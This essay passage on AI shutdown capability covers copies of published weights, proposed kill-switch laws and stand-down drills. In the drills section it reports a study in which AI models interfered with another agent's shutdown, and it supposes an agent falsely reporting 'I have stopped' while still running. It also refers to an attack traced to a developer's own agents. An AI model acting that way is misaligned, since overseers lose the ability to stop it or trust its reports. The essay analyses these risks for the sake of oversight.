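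People can also notice a danger and not use the means they have to stop it. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. A few tried to help, but none of them pressed the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. If people can hesitate to stop an escalator, an engineer on a night shift may well hesitate to turn off a product with millions of users. A company can reduce the delay by telling its night staff in advance that they may stop a model and will not be punished for a false alarm.

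A company that uses someone else's model has even less power to shut it down. It can disconnect the model from its own systems, but its shutdown authority "ends at your own integration", as Alex Goryachev writes in a blog post for businesses. He says companies most often ask him who may turn off an agent that goes wrong at 11 p.m. on a Saturday, and how long that takes. According to TechTarget, some companies already ask AI suppliers to put shutdown capabilities in their contracts. Such a contract can give a customer the right to request a shutdown, but the supplier still has to carry it out.

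### Copies and other countries

Some developers publish their models' weights. Once someone else has downloaded them, the developer alone can no longer shut down every copy. This is one of the few cases in which we can date the loss of an option almost exactly, even though the model itself doesn't change. If someone steals the weights instead, the developer may not find out for months, if at all.

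Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission told a photo company, Everalbum, to delete models it had developed from users' biometric data without proper consent. A similar order in 2024 covered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Each company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Perez points out that outsiders can't readily check such a statement, because copying weights is quick and further training can make a copy hard to recognise. These cases were still easier in one respect than deleting a published model, because the regulator knew which company held the models, while a published model may have thousands of holders whom nobody has listed.

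It may be easier to act on the few companies that many holders depend on. In 2014 the European Union's highest court held that Google could be required to remove certain links from searches for a person's name. People could then limit access to old material about themselves without taking every publisher to court. Orders to a few hosting companies might similarly stop many copies of the largest models at once, because those models need powerful computers, which many users rent. Perez proposes an emergency power of this kind. Such a power wouldn't reach anyone who owns enough computers to run a copy at home or in an office.

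It may be impossible to stop every copy of a published model, but stopping most of them could still be worthwhile, depending on the aim. Suppose a thousand people are each running a copy, and orders to hosting companies stop 950 of the copies. This may be a great success if the aim was to reduce fraud, but it has failed if the aim was to prevent something that a single copy could do.

Governments would have to agree before they could stop systems across borders. The order about Fable 5 cut off users all over the world because the government that gave it had authority over the developer. The same government couldn't give that order to a developer in China. Even courts disagree about how far an order should extend. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove certain search results worldwide, while the EU's court declined to require worldwide removal in another case.

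In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to deliberately slow AI development, which suggests that they didn't think one existed. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the legal research institute LawAI, proposes an agreement. Some US lawmakers want their own country to act first. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that House and Senate bills would create a new federal department, and that the House version would pause advanced AI development until the department had safety rules in place. Critics of such measures say that slowing American companies could weaken the country's competitiveness.

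Like the ten countries that share a fish stock, these governments cannot act together until they agree. Better off-switches would therefore do little for this option, beyond making it easier for governments to check that the others had used theirs.

### Whether authority or technology is missing

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, to study whether harmful AI systems keep running more often because people lack the technology to stop them or because they lack the authority. Two language models from rival companies each independently classified 1,400 incidents, and Perez settled the disagreements by rules fixed in advance. He kept the 1,213 incidents in which AI was central to the harm.

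Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the incidents, or 80%. In 632 incidents, a way to stop the system would have been possible but did not exist. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these, and technology was missing in the other 126.

Many of the incidents involve deepfakes, fraud or biased risk scores, where someone had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that 80% of AI systems have no off switch. When a system did physical harm or acted with little human supervision, people more often lacked the technology to intervene. Those systems resemble the ones people worry about losing control of, but they are rare in the database, so the totals mostly describe other kinds of systems.

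The database also leaves out most successes. If an engineer notices a fault and stops a model before it hurts anyone, there is usually nothing to report. The 80% is a share of harms that became public, so it doesn't measure how often attempts to stop a system succeed.

The classification is also least reliable on whether a stop was possible. Before Perez resolved the differences between them, the two language models' labels matched in about 80% of the incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. This isn't surprising, because reporters may well write about what ended an incident, but they rarely write about what would have happened if someone had tried something else.

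Perez also surveyed 40 laws and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping systems, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may restart. For example, the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar, but according to Perez, it doesn't specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence.

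### What the proposed laws would check

The main US federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), House bill H.R. 9917. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The bill would require large AI companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop inference, cut off users' access and shut their systems down. If the Department of Homeland Security determined that a serious incident had occurred, it could order a company to do any of these things. A company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

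The bill doesn't specify any periodic test of this capability. It provides for an audit only after a company has confirmed that it carried out an order, so the first test of the switch could come in an emergency. A technical defect also wouldn't count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. That is fair to a company that looks for faults, but a company that never tests its switch won't discover that it is broken, so the 30 days won't start. The department could partly make up for this, since it would write the detailed rules, revise them every year and have the power to investigate.

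The bill also has gaps. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and only if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this would leave out a model in its first year on sale, as Fable 5 was in June, although the department could change the definition. The bill doesn't mention training runs. It also excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" from the incidents that companies must report. This is reasonable because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and would otherwise have to report it every day, but the Hugging Face attack began in a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the bill would cover such an incident.

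California is considering a stricter approach. Newsom's order of 18 September asked experts to recommend, among other things, how an independent organisation could verify "on an ongoing basis" that a kill switch works, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports. The order also asked the experts to count loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack as critical safety incidents, but it didn't require anyone to build a switch. Repeated checks by an outsider are much closer than an audit after the event to the proof tests that engineers use for safety equipment.

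The experts' report, released in November, recommends that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state could order a shutdown if a company refused to act. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control. An order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed.

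Officials can act on a decision sooner if their order doesn't have to wait for a court, but they still have to hear about the danger first. The experts would give companies 48 hours to report a critical incident, instead of the current 15 days. If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack within 48 hours of tracing it to its own agents, the state would have heard by 22 July, nine days after the attack ended. Faster reports could help officials prevent the next incident, but they would come too late to stop one that lasts two days.

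The independence of the testers matters too. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them. The experts therefore suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself. This would be especially valuable for a shutdown test, because a company that chose its own tester could also influence how hard the test was.

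None of these proposals was law by late November. H.R. 9917 was still in committee on 26 November, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the session ended in early January. California has no such shutdown power today, and its recommendations need legislation, which legislators could introduce from 7 December. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, but the Senate blocked the request, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single senator can block such a request, so this is poor evidence of how a vote would go. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

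### Options that nobody has tried

No large developer is publicly known to have stopped all of its systems at once, but that doesn't mean the option is lost. A developer controls its own computers or rents them from firms that do, its staff stop individual jobs every week, and it can cut off power or network connections as a last resort. A determined developer could very likely stop all of its systems within several days.

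A complete shutdown within an hour is less certain. Suppose a developer's models run in ten data centres, each with a 98% chance of stopping completely within the hour. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten stop in time is 0.98^10, or 82%. With 20 data centres, it falls to 67%. A shared cause could make failure more or less likely. For instance, all the centres might depend on authorisation from one person, who might be on a plane. A company that says "we can shut everything down" should therefore say how long it would take.

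Some critics say that the incidents of 2026 reflect poor engineering rather than lost control. They may be right about the cause, but if an attempt to shut a system down would have failed on a given day, that option wasn't open that day, whatever the reason. The cause matters more for deciding what to do next. A company can usually repair bad engineering, so a loss of this kind needn't be irreversible, and it would be wrong to treat it as a point of no return for AI in general.

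Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the term "capability-control gap" for the difference between what AI systems can do and people's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They point out that a widening gap doesn't by itself show that control has become inadequate, because the existing safeguards may have had plenty of margin, and that a gap that isn't widening may already be unsafe. People therefore have to check the particular safeguard to know whether it is adequate.

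### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a test called the "stand-down drill". An organisation tells an AI agent to stop, then checks that the agent can no longer reach any of the organisation's systems and is no longer doing anything. The article argues that an organisation should give agents no access to its systems until it is sure they will obey an order to stop.

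In a shutdown drill, testers do better to check whether the agent's accounts still work and whether any of its tasks are still running than to rely on its reply. An agent could send a message such as "I have stopped" while its tasks were still running.

The article also says that organisations must run the drill with agents working as a team, because testing one agent at a time can miss what several can do together. A September 2026 study gives this advice some support. AI models interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in controls. Models may recognise that they are being tested, so a pass is more informative when the drill also confirms that people can cut off access without the agents' cooperation.

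A shutdown drill run by the company's best engineer on a Tuesday morning doesn't show whether the people on duty at 11 p.m. on a Saturday could stop the system. An organisation could test this by picking the hour at random and having whoever is on duty carry out the stop while someone else times each step.

Drills may cause serious disruption when many services rely on a model. A sudden stop can also be dangerous. Perez contrasts escalators, which almost anyone can safely stop, with chemical plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, and railways, where stopping one train affects others. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent messages, stopping the model for an hour may delay treatment. H.R. 9917 would require the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The department would also have to consider requiring measures short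 of a full stop, such as slowing a system down or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

A developer can limit the harm from a shutdown drill by stopping one region at a time, at a quiet hour and with a warning to customers. Over a year it could test the switch in every region. But when only one region stops, its work can move to the others, which couldn't happen if they all stopped together. Regional drills would therefore show that each switch works, but not how customers would cope with a full shutdown. To learn that, the developer could ask some customers to practise doing without the model for an hour, or to change to an older one.

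The 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5 was in effect an unplanned shutdown drill. Customers could have recorded which of their services stopped, how quickly they found a substitute and what the disruption cost them. A drill soon after launch is cheap, but its results would go out of date as businesses came to rely on the model more heavily, so it can't replace one a year later.
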